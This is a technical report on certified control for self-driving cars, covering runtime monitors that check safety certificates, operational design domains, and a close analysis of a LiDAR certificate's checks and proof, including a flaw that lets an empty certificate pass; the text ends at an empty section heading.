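# Operational envelopes and the validity of safety certificates in autonomous driving

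## Background: driving software, runtime monitors and safety certificates

In certified control, a safety design for self-driving cars, the driving software must justify each action before the car carries it out. Many times a second, the software produces a certificate, which contains a proposed action and evidence that the action is safe at that moment, such as selected sensor readings. A small separate program, the monitor, checks each certificate and blocks the action if the check fails.

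Suppose a car with this design is following its lane as snow begins to fall. Its laser scanner detects the flakes, the software discards them, and the remaining readings still show that the lane ahead is clear. As the snow thickens, so many laser pulses hit flakes that the remaining readings are too sparse to rule out a stopped car. The software can no longer produce a certificate for driving on, so the monitor blocks the action and the car brakes. Engineers didn't have to write a rule for how much snow is too much, because the software can't produce the certificate without enough readings of the road. When a car leaves the conditions its designers had in mind, the software may stop producing certificates, as it does here, or it may keep producing certificates that pass the monitor's check even though the road ahead is unsafe.

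### From laser pulses to steering

Driving software usually works in stages. Perception software turns raw readings from sensors (cameras, radar, LiDAR) into a description of the scene, including where the lane runs, where a cyclist is and how fast the cyclist is moving. Planning software picks a path and a speed through the scene, and control software converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, which the car's actuators carry out. Perception relies heavily on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. Errors in one stage can affect later stages. If perception misses the cyclist, even a flawless planner may choose a path through the cyclist's position.

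LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser pulses. The unit fires a pulse in a known direction and times the echo. An echo that returns after about 200 nanoseconds comes from a surface 30 metres away. Each echo gives a point in three dimensions, and the points from a full sweep form a "point cloud". The one-tenth-scale model car in *Certified Control*, a 2020 draft by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, had a LiDAR unit with only sixteen rows of rotating sensors. Each row produced thousands of points per scan, so the picture was much finer from side to side than from top to bottom.

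A LiDAR point is evidence that something reflected light at a certain spot. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) notes that it is also direct physical evidence of an uninterrupted line from the LiDAR unit to that spot. Certified control depends on these lines. Enough of them, packed closely across the lane, rule out any obstacle larger than the gaps between them. Snow weakens this evidence because a line that ends at a nearby flake gives no information about what lies behind the flake.

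### What test miles can show

The obvious way to find out whether a self-driving car is safe is to drive it and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving this would take in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report. If the chance of a death in any mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F, a developer needs enough miles without a death to bring that chance down to 5%. Solving (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F), or roughly 3/F. At American drivers' 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

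That figure is a lower bound because it assumes no deaths. If the fatality rate equaled that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles.

When Jackson and colleagues cited the 275 million figure, the robotaxi company Waymo had claimed about 20 million miles. The gap has since almost closed: Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found 68% fewer crashes. The road evidence is now substantial for injuries but still thin for deaths, where Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The Tucson.com article *Data: Waymo robotaxis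 in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash within those miles, from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The calculation counts deaths regardless of fault, so with one death on the record, the version of Kalra and Paddock's formula that allows for failures requires about 435 million miles.

Software changes are a deeper problem than the size of the number. Jackson and colleagues credit Ben Sherman with the observation that any change to the code invalidates the statistics. Lorenzo Strigini, whose post to a system-safety mailing list Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, says more generally that the inference requires both the system and the way people use it to stay the same. Taken literally, Sherman's point is a little too strong, because updating a car's lane-change code surely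 doesn't invalidate everything its developer learned before the update. But the formula can't be used to decide how much of the old evidence to keep. Most of Waymo's published comparisons pool miles from all its software releases, partly because splitting them would weaken the statistics. The company uses other methods to decide whether a new release is ready.

Strigini's condition about use applies equally to the car in the snow. The cities in Waymo's data get no appreciable snowfall, so neither its record nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow, and even a very good record in Phoenix is weak evidence of safety in a blizzard. Guo, a researcher quoted in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026), similarly warns of selection bias because developers choose safe environments for their first deployments.

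### Arguing from the design

Engineers establish that a skyscraper will stand by analysing the forces on it, rather than by building hundreds of copies and recording how many collapse. A safety case does the same job for other systems. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For software, the most convincing part of such an argument is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification.

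Proofs of this kind take a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, where about 10,000 lines of code required some 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years. Perception software is large and also lacks a specification to prove the code against, because nobody can write down exactly which pixels make a pedestrian. That is why developers use machine learning for perception.

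One way to reduce the amount of verification is to shrink the trusted base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold. Everything outside it can fail without endangering anyone. In encrypted messaging, for example, if the programs at the two ends encrypt and decrypt correctly, even a buggy or hostile network between them cannot read a message or alter one undetected. The designers must also show that the untrusted parts cannot interfere with the trusted base.

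A runtime monitor watches the main system while it operates and intervenes when a safety property is at risk. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify with a simple, conservative controller that has been verified. Designers define a safe region, the states in which nothing has gone wrong, and within it a smaller recovery region, the states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h ten metres from a wall is still in the safe region because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the recovery region because ordinary braking can't stop it in time. Simplex therefore switches to the simple controller at the boundary of the recovery region, while that controller can still prevent a failure.

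*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal controller is sophisticated software that Boeing developed for the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller can optimise the flight freely, provided the aircraft stays within the envelope that the secondary controller could handle.

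Researchers still use Simplex as a framework. Yang, Islam and colleagues compute the recovery region with "barrier certificates", which are design-time proofs about a physical system, unlike the certificates that a car produces as it drives. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, apply the architecture to systems whose main controller may use AI. They object that existing backup designs set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

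Simplex takes the state of the world as given. In a self-driving car, it can guard against a bad decision about an obstacle 40 metres ahead, but both controllers rely on the perception software to detect the obstacle. That software, including its neural networks, therefore stays in the trusted base.

### Three demands on a monitor

Jackson and colleagues were at first attracted to the idea of a monitor that does its own simplified perception, but they gave it up. They explain why by setting out three demands on a monitor. It should be verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing. It should be tolerant, intervening only when the proposed action is a safety risk; a car that brakes hard on an empty motorway fails this demand. It should also be sensitive, keeping the car safe across an envelope that covers a wide range of typical conditions. A monitor that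 only softens a collision it could have prevented is not sensitive enough.

Chow and colleagues' 2020 draft has the same three demands, defined the same way, but calls the last two "honest" and "sound". So does Richmond's 2020 MIT master's thesis, *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*.

Either of the last two demands is easy to meet alone. A monitor can be perfectly sensitive by never letting the car move, or perfectly tolerant by never intervening. Meeting both requires an accurate picture of the surroundings, which takes software too complicated to verify. Existing systems fit this pattern. Automatic emergency braking uses radar to detect a car that is too close ahead, but it may brake too late to avoid the crash, so it is not sensitive enough. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe distances and manoeuvres, can be both tolerant and sensitive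 because it uses the car's full perception system, but a proof would have to cover that entire system.

Snow illustrates the conflict between detecting obstacles and avoiding needless braking. A simple monitor might measure the share of LiDAR points within some critical distance and brake when it exceeds 10%. It would miss a motorcycle that accounts for fewer than 10% of the points, but a threshold low enough to catch the motorcycle would make the car stop on an empty road in ordinary snowfall. (Jackson and colleagues attribute the needless braking to a threshold of 90%, which looks like a mistake, since a monitor with that threshold would hardly ever brake.) Filtering out the snowflakes first would help, but the filter would then have to be verified too.

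This argument rests on examples and does not prove that such a monitor is impossible. The 2020 draft states that the conventional monitor "fails" to satisfy all three demands, which the 2021 paper softens to "unlikely". The weaker claim seems right, because someone may yet build a perception system that is both simple enough to verify and good enough to rely on. But a designer who needs a safety case now can hardly count on that.

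### Finding and checking

Certified control removes perception from the monitor. The complex driving software, called the generator, does all the interpreting and assembles the certificate. A certificate contains the proposed action, some sensor readings and, where needed, a statement of what the readings are meant to establish, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. In the full design, each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the generator can choose which readings to include but cannot fabricate any. The monitor then applies a few fixed tests. For LiDAR, these check how far away the points are and how densely they cover the lane.

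The design works because finding an answer is often much harder than checking one. Sha illustrates this with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but want to use a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items, while a guard prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any. One pass through the list then shows whether it is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is therefore correct whatever bugs the fast program contains. In certified control, the signatures serve the same purpose as the guard, and the monitor's check corresponds to the pass through the list.

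In Jackson and colleagues' LiDAR experiment, the monitor took 32 lines of code and the generator took 2,162, almost 70 times as many. All but 98 of the generator's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, so the ratio for purpose-written code is only about three to one. The larger ratio is still the relevant one for safety, because a monitor that filtered out snow itself in the same way would add those libraries to the trusted base. The experiment used no machine learning. A production generator would be far larger, though its monitor would also have more to check.

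The gap does not exist for every problem. A program can prove that two networks of points and lines have the same structure by showing which point matches which, but there is no comparably simple evidence that they differ. Checking that claim seems to require trying every possible match, although probabilistic checks can help. Certified control therefore suits claims that a modest amount of concrete evidence can settle, and "nothing large is in the lane within stopping distance" is a good candidate.

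The division of labour between an untrusted supplier and a checker predates self-driving cars. In proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, the supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys certain safety rules, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. That proof covers every run of the program, whereas a driving certificate covers one action at one moment, so the car needs a new one almost immediately.

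Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues introduced certified control at a workshop in July 2019, in *Certified Control for Self‑Driving Cars*. They called the monitor an "interlock" and justified the design mainly on the grounds that generating a certificate is usually much harder than checking it. Richmond's thesis of May 2020, supported by the Toyota Research Institute, developed the LiDAR certificate. The 2021 paper added a formal verification of the LiDAR monitor.

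The trusted base includes the sensors, the low-level controller and the actuators as well as the monitor. A LiDAR unit that reports false distances can defeat even a perfect monitor. The car also needs a fallback, such as braking, pulling over or handing control to a person, for when the monitor blocks an action or the car leaves the conditions it was built for. Handing over control can fail because people who supervise automation tend to stop paying attention. Braking can be dangerous if the road is icy and another vehicle is following closely.

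## Four meanings of "operational envelope"

Jackson and colleagues write that the certificate criteria represent the "operational envelope considered by the designers", and that outside it the car will probably be unable to generate a valid certificate. That envelope could mean the conditions the developer has declared, those in which somebody has tested the car, those in which the software can satisfy the monitor, or those in which satisfying the monitor means the car can safely keep driving. A clear day on familiar streets may fall within all four, but in snow a car can leave one within a second while remaining inside another.

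### What the developer declares

The declared conditions are officially called the operational design domain (ODD). The usual definition comes from J3016, a document from the engineering association SAE International that also defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a human could drive). *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) quotes the 2021 wording, which defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". The definition's open list of examples includes restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The September 2026 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE, 2026), sums up Levels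 3 and 4 as automated driving "under defined conditions". A person must be ready to take over at Level 3 but not at Level 4.

An ODD belongs to a driving feature rather than to a car. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the joint edition of J3016, gives the examples of a Level 3 feature for heavy traffic on access-controlled freeways and a Level 4 feature for a city centre with a boundary drawn on a map. A car with both features could be inside one feature's ODD and outside the other's at the same time.

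To write an ODD, a developer needs a vocabulary. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), usually called ISO 34503, supplies one as a hierarchy with three branches:

- Scenery elements stay in one place, like roads, junctions and signs. A drawbridge counts as scenery because its location doesn't change when it opens.
- Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, lighting and data connections.
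- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself.

BSI, the British standards body, published an earlier vocabulary, PAS 1883, in 2020. According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), PAS 1883 contributed to ISO's standard and is now a guide to applying it. According to BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the guide's scope includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain over space and time, as well as extra attributes for vehicle types and vulnerable road users.

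ISO's rules make it easy for a developer to declare more than they intended. A broad attribute includes everything beneath it, so a developer who lists only "rainfall" has declared the car fit for a downpour. If the car can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, the developer must state that limit. A zone such as a port likewise includes everything inside it unless the developer explicitly excludes it. Limits can also depend on one another or on time. ISO's examples include a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain, and a boundary that allows up to two minutes of heavy rain.

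An ODD describes the conditions in which a developer intends the system to work, and the developer can get them wrong. The ISO standard is not entirely consistent about this. Its scope refers to conditions in which the system is "designed to function", while its introduction refers to conditions in which the system can drive safely. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain*, an introduction to the subject from the German research organisation, treats any driving outside the ODD as unsafe. That is a sensible operating rule, but a declared ODD may include conditions the car can't handle or leave out conditions it can.

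### An ODD that a computer can read

Shakeri puts the definition into set notation. Suppose n attributes describe the driving environment, and Tᵢ is the set of values that attribute i can take. The operational domain (OD) is every possible combination of values:

OD = T₁ × T₂ × … × Tₙ

A specification, Spec, is a logical formula that is true or false of each combination. The ODD is the part of the operational domain where the formula is true:

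ODD = { x ∈ OD : Spec(x) is true }

Three road types (motorway, regional and rural) and a yes-or-no attribute for pedestrians give an operational domain of six combinations. An ODD of "motorways without pedestrians" contains one of them. The car's current operational domain is the combination of values around it at that moment, and the car is inside its ODD exactly when Spec is true of that combination. Shakeri concludes that the contents of ISO 34503 are misnamed, because a vocabulary of roads and weather describes the operational domain, from which each developer selects an ODD.

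Formal notation also reveals choices that are easy to miss in ordinary language. Shakeri's example allows driving "up to" 60 km/h, but the formula requires speed < 60, so a car doing exactly 60 would violate the formula even though the wording permits it.

ASAM (2025), an association that publishes standards for vehicle development, released a common data model for machine-readable ODDs called OpenODD 1.0.0. One of the formats it supports is YAML, plain text that uses indentation to show structure. Here is a small invented ODD for a shuttle bus, in the YAML style that Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, use for a parking assistant:

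```yaml
shuttle_route:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    road_type: distributor_road
    road_is_mapped: true
    speed: "<= 70 km/h"
    rainfall: "< 2.5 mm/h"
    visibility: ">= 1000 m"

too_fast_for_weather:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    precipitation:
      - rain
      - snow
    speed: "> 40 km/h"

shuttle_odd:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - shuttle_route
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - too_fast_for_weather
```

A distributor road links main roads with local streets. The shuttle is inside its ODD when every line of the first block is true and the second block, taken as a whole, is false:

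(distributor road ∧ mapped ∧ speed ≤ 70 ∧ rainfall < 2.5 ∧ visibility ≥ 1000) ∧ ¬((rain ∨ snow) ∧ speed > 40)

In light snow with 1,500 metres of visibility, the shuttle is outside its ODD at 50 km/h, but slowing to 40 km/h brings it back inside.

Rafie and colleagues built a tool to automate this check. It translates the specification and the current situation into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true. Their parking assistant's ODD is limited to curved parking lots more than 12 metres long, except places that have a puddle or snow cover and are also on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. For a curved, 13-metre lot that is snow-covered and on the shoulder, Z3 finds that the formulas cannot all be true, so the situation is outside the ODD. The tool can also check a specification alone for contradictions that would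 leave the ODD empty.

The shuttle's specification has no contradictions, but it has gaps. Hail is neither rain nor snow, so the formula allows the shuttle to drive through hail at 70 km/h. The specification also has no attribute for objects lying in the road. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a missing attribute may take any value, so the road may have anything on it. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, instead use restrictive definitions, which include only what the developer has listed. This closes the gaps, but every real street contains something that nobody listed, so on a strict reading such an ODD might contain no real streets. ISO accepts that no practical ODD definition will cover everything a car may meet where it operates.

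Automatic checks of the document also have limits. Pkl, a configuration language from Apple, can reject values outside a preset range. When Skoglund and colleagues entered a speed limit of 31 in a template with a maximum of 30, Pkl reported an error. Such a check catches mistakes in the specification, but it cannot establish whether the car is safe at 30.

### Separating the four sets

Each of the four meanings of "envelope" is given a letter below. The letters and the division into four are this report's own and do not appear in the standards or papers. A "situation" here includes the state of the car's sensors and software as well as the state of the road.

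- D, the declared ODD, contains the situations that satisfy the developer's specification.
- E, the evidence envelope, contains the conditions actually represented in the tests, simulations or data behind a safety claim.
- C, the certifiable set, contains the situations in which the generator can produce a certificate that the monitor accepts.
- V, the validity domain, contains the situations in which the certificate's assumptions hold, so that acceptance really implies the safety property.

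Jackson and colleagues refer to something like E just before they discuss their own envelope. They describe a monitor by Mauritz, Howar and Rausch that compares live driving with earlier tests and warns when the car goes beyond "the envelope implicitly defined by those tests". E can be smaller than D, for example if a developer includes light snow in D after testing only in Phoenix. E can also extend beyond D, because ISO asks developers to test outside D too, for instance to confirm that the system rejects attempts to switch it on there.

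E has no sharp boundary. Whether a test in 2 mm of rain an hour also covers 2.3 mm is a matter of judgement, and other cases are much harder to judge. Jackson and colleagues tested their snow certificate by dropping confetti-like paper in front of a model car. Whether real snow belongs in E depends on how closely LiDAR readings of the paper match those of snow.

C depends on the sensors, the generator and the monitor's thresholds. The thresholds set an outer limit, since no generator can get a certificate accepted if the available readings fail the checks. A poor generator makes C smaller still. For example, a bug may stop it from assembling a certificate even when it has good readings of an empty road.

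V depends on which safety property the certificate is meant to establish. Jackson and colleagues' proof for their LiDAR certificate supports only a narrow property, that the lane within the stopping distance contains no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps between points. The proof mainly assumes that the sensor reports true distances. But a passenger wants to know whether it is safe to drive on, which also requires assuming that nothing small or thin enough to fit through the gaps is dangerous. V is therefore smaller for the passenger's property, which is the one that matters below.

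The sets can change independently. Replacing 1000 with 500 in the shuttle's YAML file would enlarge D without affecting the other three. If engineers double the gap the monitor permits between LiDAR points, C grows because sparser readings now pass, and V shrinks because the certificate's argument must now assume that nothing dangerous fits through the larger gap. The car then brakes less often, but each accepted reading is weaker evidence that the road is clear.

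More generally, D and C can be expected to differ because a specification can separate two situations only if they differ in one of its attributes. For example, two moments of light snow may have the same road, speed and visibility, but in one of them a flurry close to the sensor blocks its view of part of the lane. D contains both moments or neither, while C contains only one, so the sets cannot be equal. Adding an attribute for the density of LiDAR readings would separate the two moments, but the ODD would then describe the car's sensor data rather than the driving conditions, and an operator could hardly use it to decide in the morning whether to send the shuttle out.

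### Four outcomes

Each time the car needs a certificate, the monitor either accepts one or it doesn't. Combining that with the facts on the road gives four outcomes:

| Monitor | On the road | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts (inside C) | The certificate's assumptions hold (inside V) | Accepted and valid |
| Accepts (inside C) | An assumption is false (outside V) | Silent failure |
| Refuses (outside C) | The proposed action was safe | Needless refusal |
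| Refuses (outside C) | The proposed action was unsafe | Intended trigger |

"Refuses" here includes cases where a certificate arrives too late or not at all. D and E don't appear in the table. A developer's declaration and test record may be good reasons to expect a particular outcome, but they don't determine it.

A silent failure does not always cause a crash. If a faulty LiDAR unit reports a clear road and the road happens to be clear, the car drives on safely, but only by luck, and nobody gets a warning. Silent failures are therefore hard to count from crash records.

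Refusals, however, are easy to count but hard to classify. The monitor detects only that it lacks an acceptable certificate, so it reacts the same way whether the missing readings hid a stopped lorry or an empty road. Engineers may be able to tell which it was later, from other sensors or from what the car met further on, but sometimes even hindsight doesn't settle it. Jackson and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket disaster, in which an operand error made the inertial guidance system shut down. They say it is uncertain whether the flight would have succeeded if the system had ignored the error.

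### Some hard cases

At 40 km/h on a dry, mapped distributor road with good visibility, the shuttle is well inside D. If the road is empty, it gets a certificate that is both accepted and valid. The next case is the same road with an unusual object on it.

If the object is a rock, it leaves a hole in the LiDAR coverage, the monitor rejects the certificate and the shuttle brakes, as its designers intended. A paper bag of the same size leaves the same hole, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor cannot distinguish the two. The shuttle therefore also brakes for the bag, even if driving over it would be harmless. A tall, very thin pole is more dangerous because it returns few echoes. If the generator mistakes them for noise and leaves them out, the remaining points may still be close enough together for the monitor to accept the certificate, and the shuttle then drives into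 the pole.

All four outcomes have now occurred on one stretch of road, while every attribute in the specification kept the same value. A developer could add an attribute for debris, but the shuttle would then need to recognise debris to know that it had left its ODD. That would require perception software, which certified control was supposed to keep out of the trusted base.

Light snow inside the ODD causes a different problem. The developer promised that the shuttle could drive in it, but the shuttle can't always do so. The specification allows a speed of 40 km/h with 1,500 metres of visibility, but under those conditions flakes near the sensor leave a gap in the coverage, so the monitor refuses. If the lane is empty, the refusal is unnecessary, even though every part of the system has worked correctly.

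The possible responses change different sets. Removing snow from the specification makes D match the shuttle's behaviour better, but keeps the shuttle in the depot on many days when it could have driven. A better filter or a second sensor might enlarge C without weakening the checks. Loosening the checks would also enlarge C, but with the loss of safety already described. A developer who thinks of all these options as "adjusting the envelope" could easily choose the last one without noticing that loss.

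The reverse can happen when the shuttle takes a wrong turn onto a road that is missing from its map. The weather is fine, the LiDAR readings are dense and every check passes. The shuttle has left D, but it is still inside C, so the monitor raises no alarm. This may be a silent failure, depending on whether the certificate relied on the map. Jackson and colleagues' LiDAR certificate takes the edges of the lane as given, and they treat finding the lane as a separate problem with its own certificate. If the shuttle's lane edges come from the map alone, they may be wrong on the unmapped road, and the certificate may then establish that the wrong strip of ground is clear. If the shuttle instead finds the lane reliably with its camera, the certificate's assumptions may all hold, and acceptance is then valid outside the ODD. Under Fraunhofer's rule, both cases would count as unsafe.

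In both cases, the monitor does not detect that the shuttle has left its ODD. Detecting this requires a separate check of current conditions against the specification.

### What Jackson's sentence claims

The sentence about the "operational envelope considered by the designers" is about C. Its subject is the certificate criteria, and outside the envelope the car probably can't generate a valid certificate. Jackson and colleagues use "valid" for a certificate that passes the checks, so the word doesn't refer to V. Their appendix describes the certificate's specification as the "validity rules" that the monitor applies, and they say that a valid certificate could exist with a tall, skinny object in the way. The monitor would accept that certificate even though the situation is outside V.

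If the envelope is C, the sentence is true by definition, because C contains exactly the situations in which an acceptable certificate is possible. But the words "considered by the designers" and "likely" suggest a more substantial claim. Designers choose the checks with certain conditions in mind, and the hope is that C will not extend far beyond those conditions. This is plausible for heavy snow, which removes the readings that the checks require, but much less plausible for an unmapped road, which leaves the readings intact.

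Anyone who reads the ODD or the validity domain into the sentence therefore takes on a further claim, and the claims need separate proofs:

- C ⊆ D: the monitor never accepts a certificate outside the ODD. The unmapped road is a counterexample.
- D ⊆ C: the car can always get a certificate inside the ODD. Light snow is a counterexample.
- C ⊆ V: acceptance always implies that the action is safe. The thin pole is a counterexample.

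C ⊆ V matters most for preventing collisions. If it held, a shuttle that continued along an unmapped road would breach its developer's declaration, and perhaps its permit, but each action the monitor accepted would still be safe. If it fails, the car can collide even when C and D agree perfectly, since the pole stands on a road that is inside both. A developer could make the weaker claim C ∩ D ⊆ V, that acceptance implies safety as long as the car is inside its ODD. This is probably easier to defend, because the developer can use the ODD to exclude conditions in which the assumptions fail, but the car then needs another way to detect that it has left the ODD.

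## How a LiDAR certificate's checks set its limits

Jackson and colleagues designed three certificates but verified the monitor for only one, the LiDAR certificate, which lets a car keep driving through snow. A few numbers in the monitor's checks determine whether it misses a thin pole and whether a flurry of snow stops the car. The main one is the largest gap the monitor permits between LiDAR points. The certificate is short enough to work through completely, and doing so reveals limits beyond those its designers list.

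### What the certificate contains

The certificate supports a single action, which is to carry on in lane. Its evidence is a set of LiDAR points arranged in horizontal rows, like the rows in which the sensor scans. Each point has three coordinates in metres, measured forward, right and up from the sensor. The certificate also includes:

- a nominal height for each row
- the left, right, top and bottom edges of the lane's cross-section
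- d, the stopping distance
- w, the largest permitted sideways gap between neighbouring points in a row
- h, the largest permitted vertical gap between neighbouring rows
- s, the furthest a point may stray above or below its row's nominal height

The monitor accepts the certificate only if it passes three checks:

- Distance: every point is at least d ahead.
- Spread: every row reaches both side edges of the lane, and the rows together reach from its top edge to its bottom edge.
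- Density: no gap exceeds w within a row or h between rows, and no point strays more than s from its row's height.

A full scan has more than 25,000 points, but the monitor needs very few of them. After removing the points that look like snow, the generator takes the leftmost remaining point in each row, jumps to the furthest point within w of it, and repeats until it has crossed the lane. Richmond found that this left about 70 points and cut the monitor's running time from 3.3 to 0.6 milliseconds, while the generator's rose from 7.0 to 9.6 milliseconds.

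Richmond's thesis uses a mailbox to show how the checks work together. The mailbox is 1 metre tall and 25 cm wide, and it stands 10 metres ahead of a car that needs more than 10 metres to stop. If a faulty generator includes any point on the mailbox, the distance check fails. If it leaves them all out, the rows have a 25 cm hole and the density check fails. If it ends the rows before they reach the mailbox, the spread check fails. (The sensor's signatures stop it from inventing points to fill the hole.)

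### Measuring gaps on a plane

Neighbouring points in a row can lie at very different depths. One pulse might hit a hedge 40 metres away and the next a barn 80 metres away. The two points are about 40 metres apart, yet only something very narrow could stand between the two pulses near the car. What matters is the angle between the pulses, and the monitor measures it indirectly by projecting every point onto an upright plane at the stopping distance. A point x metres forward, y right and z up moves along its own line of sight to

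(d, ky, kz), where k = d / x

Suppose the stopping distance is 20 metres, and the hedge and barn points are 1.0 and 2.1 metres to the right. The hedge point, with k = 20/40, lands 50 cm to the right on the plane, and the barn point, with k = 20/80, lands 52.5 cm to the right. The monitor compares the 2.5 cm gap between them with w.

An obstacle closer than the plane at the stopping distance blocks a patch of that plane larger than itself, just as a hand near a lamp casts a large shadow. So if no obstacle wider than w can go undetected at the stopping distance, none can go undetected closer in, as long as its shadow falls inside the lane's rectangle.

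### The line segment lemma

The step from small gaps to no large obstacles rests on a fact about points on a line. Let x₀, …, xₙ₋₁ be the points, let left and right be the ends of the stretch they should cover, and suppose that for some distance δ:

|x₀ − left| ≤ δ

|xₙ₋₁ − right| ≤ δ

|xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁| ≤ δ for every pair of neighbours

Then every segment that lies between left and right and is longer than δ contains at least one of the points.

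Jackson and colleagues prove this case by case, but a single argument covers all the cases. With left and right added to the list as extra points, every step along it is at most δ. Let a segment run from a to b, with b − a > δ. The entry that follows the last one before a is at or beyond a. It is also at most δ past the entry before it, so it is less than a + δ, and therefore less than b, which places it inside the segment. The extra point at the right end lies beyond b, so this entry must be one of the xᵢ.

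The monitor's code applies a slightly different condition: each row must reach the lane's edges but may extend any distance past them. The same walk works if it starts from x₀ instead of the lane's edge.

The lemma, applied to the points in a row with δ = w, means that nothing wider than w can cross the row without covering a point. It also applies to the row heights with δ = h, so anything taller than h must cross the height of some row. Finally, if a solid obstacle within the stopping distance covered one of the points, the laser pulse would have hit it and the sensor would have reported a shorter distance.

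### What acceptance implies

Jackson and colleagues conclude that when the monitor accepts a certificate, no obstacle both wider than w and taller than h + s is in the lane within the stopping distance. The monitor can therefore miss a plank lying on the road, which is too low, just as it can miss the thin pole, which is too narrow. The conclusion also needs some corrections.

The height should be h + 2s, because points in one row may stray upwards by s while points in the row below stray downwards by s. With h = 10 cm and s = 2 cm, the paper's formula rules out obstacles taller than 12 cm. But the rows can be 14 cm apart in places, so an obstacle 13 cm tall could fit between them.

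The checks exclude only obstacles whose outline contains a solid upright rectangle wider than w and taller than h + 2s, so "wider" and "taller" can't refer to an obstacle's overall dimensions. A leaning pole may span 1 metre across and 2 metres in height and still pass between the points, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Richmond describes a worse case, a solid shape like a flight of stairs whose steps fall exactly out of line with the scan rows. A trailer loaded with pipes might not contain such a rectangle either. In their 2019 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues noted that pulses could pass through the pipes and make the trailer seem further away than it is.

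The certificate also covers a region smaller than the lane. The pulses spread out from a single sensor and span the lane's full cross-section only at the stopping distance, so they cover a pyramid lying on its side with its tip at the car. For a lane 3.7 metres wide, a stopping distance of 53 metres and a sensor 1.8 metres above the road, the pyramid is only 70 cm wide ten metres ahead of the car, and its lower edge is about 1.5 metres above the road. A small child standing there would be entirely underneath it. Earlier certificates, issued when the car was further back, would have covered that patch of road, so an object that had been there all along should have caused a refusal, but a child who has just run out from between parked cars would not have. Spreading the points more widely would solve this only if the monitor used a different required distance for each direction, because low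 pulses hit the road, and wide ones hit parked cars, before they reach the stopping distance.

### What Jackson and colleagues verified

Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification, by writing assertions between the lines of code and showing that each follows from what comes before. They also checked the line segment lemma for every number of points from 3 to 99 with Z3, the solver that Rafie and colleagues used for ODDs. The 99-point limit is not a problem because the written proof of the lemma covers any number of points, and an average certificate has about 70 points spread over several rows.

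The claim that the specification guarantees an obstacle-free lane lies between the two parts. Its only support beyond the lemma is a short informal argument, which is where the errors about height and shape arise, along with a more serious one. The specification never requires the list of row heights to be the same length as the list of rows. It tests the top and bottom of the lane against the row heights, which the generator supplies, and everything else against the rows. If the generator sends two row heights, one at the top of the lane and one at the bottom, and no rows, every check on the points passes because there are no points to check. The monitor as printed would therefore accept a certificate that contains no LiDAR data.

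The fix is one extra line that compares the two lengths and rejects an empty list. Signatures wouldn't help, because the row heights aren't sensor readings. The hole probably appeared when Jackson and colleagues simplified the monitor. In the version that ran on the model car, the monitor sorted the points and worked out the height range of each row itself. They later moved both jobs to the generator, and this also removed Python's sorting function from the trusted base. The monitor is 82 lines long in their 2020 draft and 32 in the 2021 paper. They describe the two versions as functionally indistinguishable, which is fair if the generator works properly, but the monitor's purpose is to guard against the generator's failures.

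So the monitor that ran on the car was not the verified one. These problems don't count much against certified control as an architecture, and a 32-line program is short enough for a reader to find such a hole. But the specification was wrong, and "formally verified" here means only that the code satisfies it.

### How speed widens the gap

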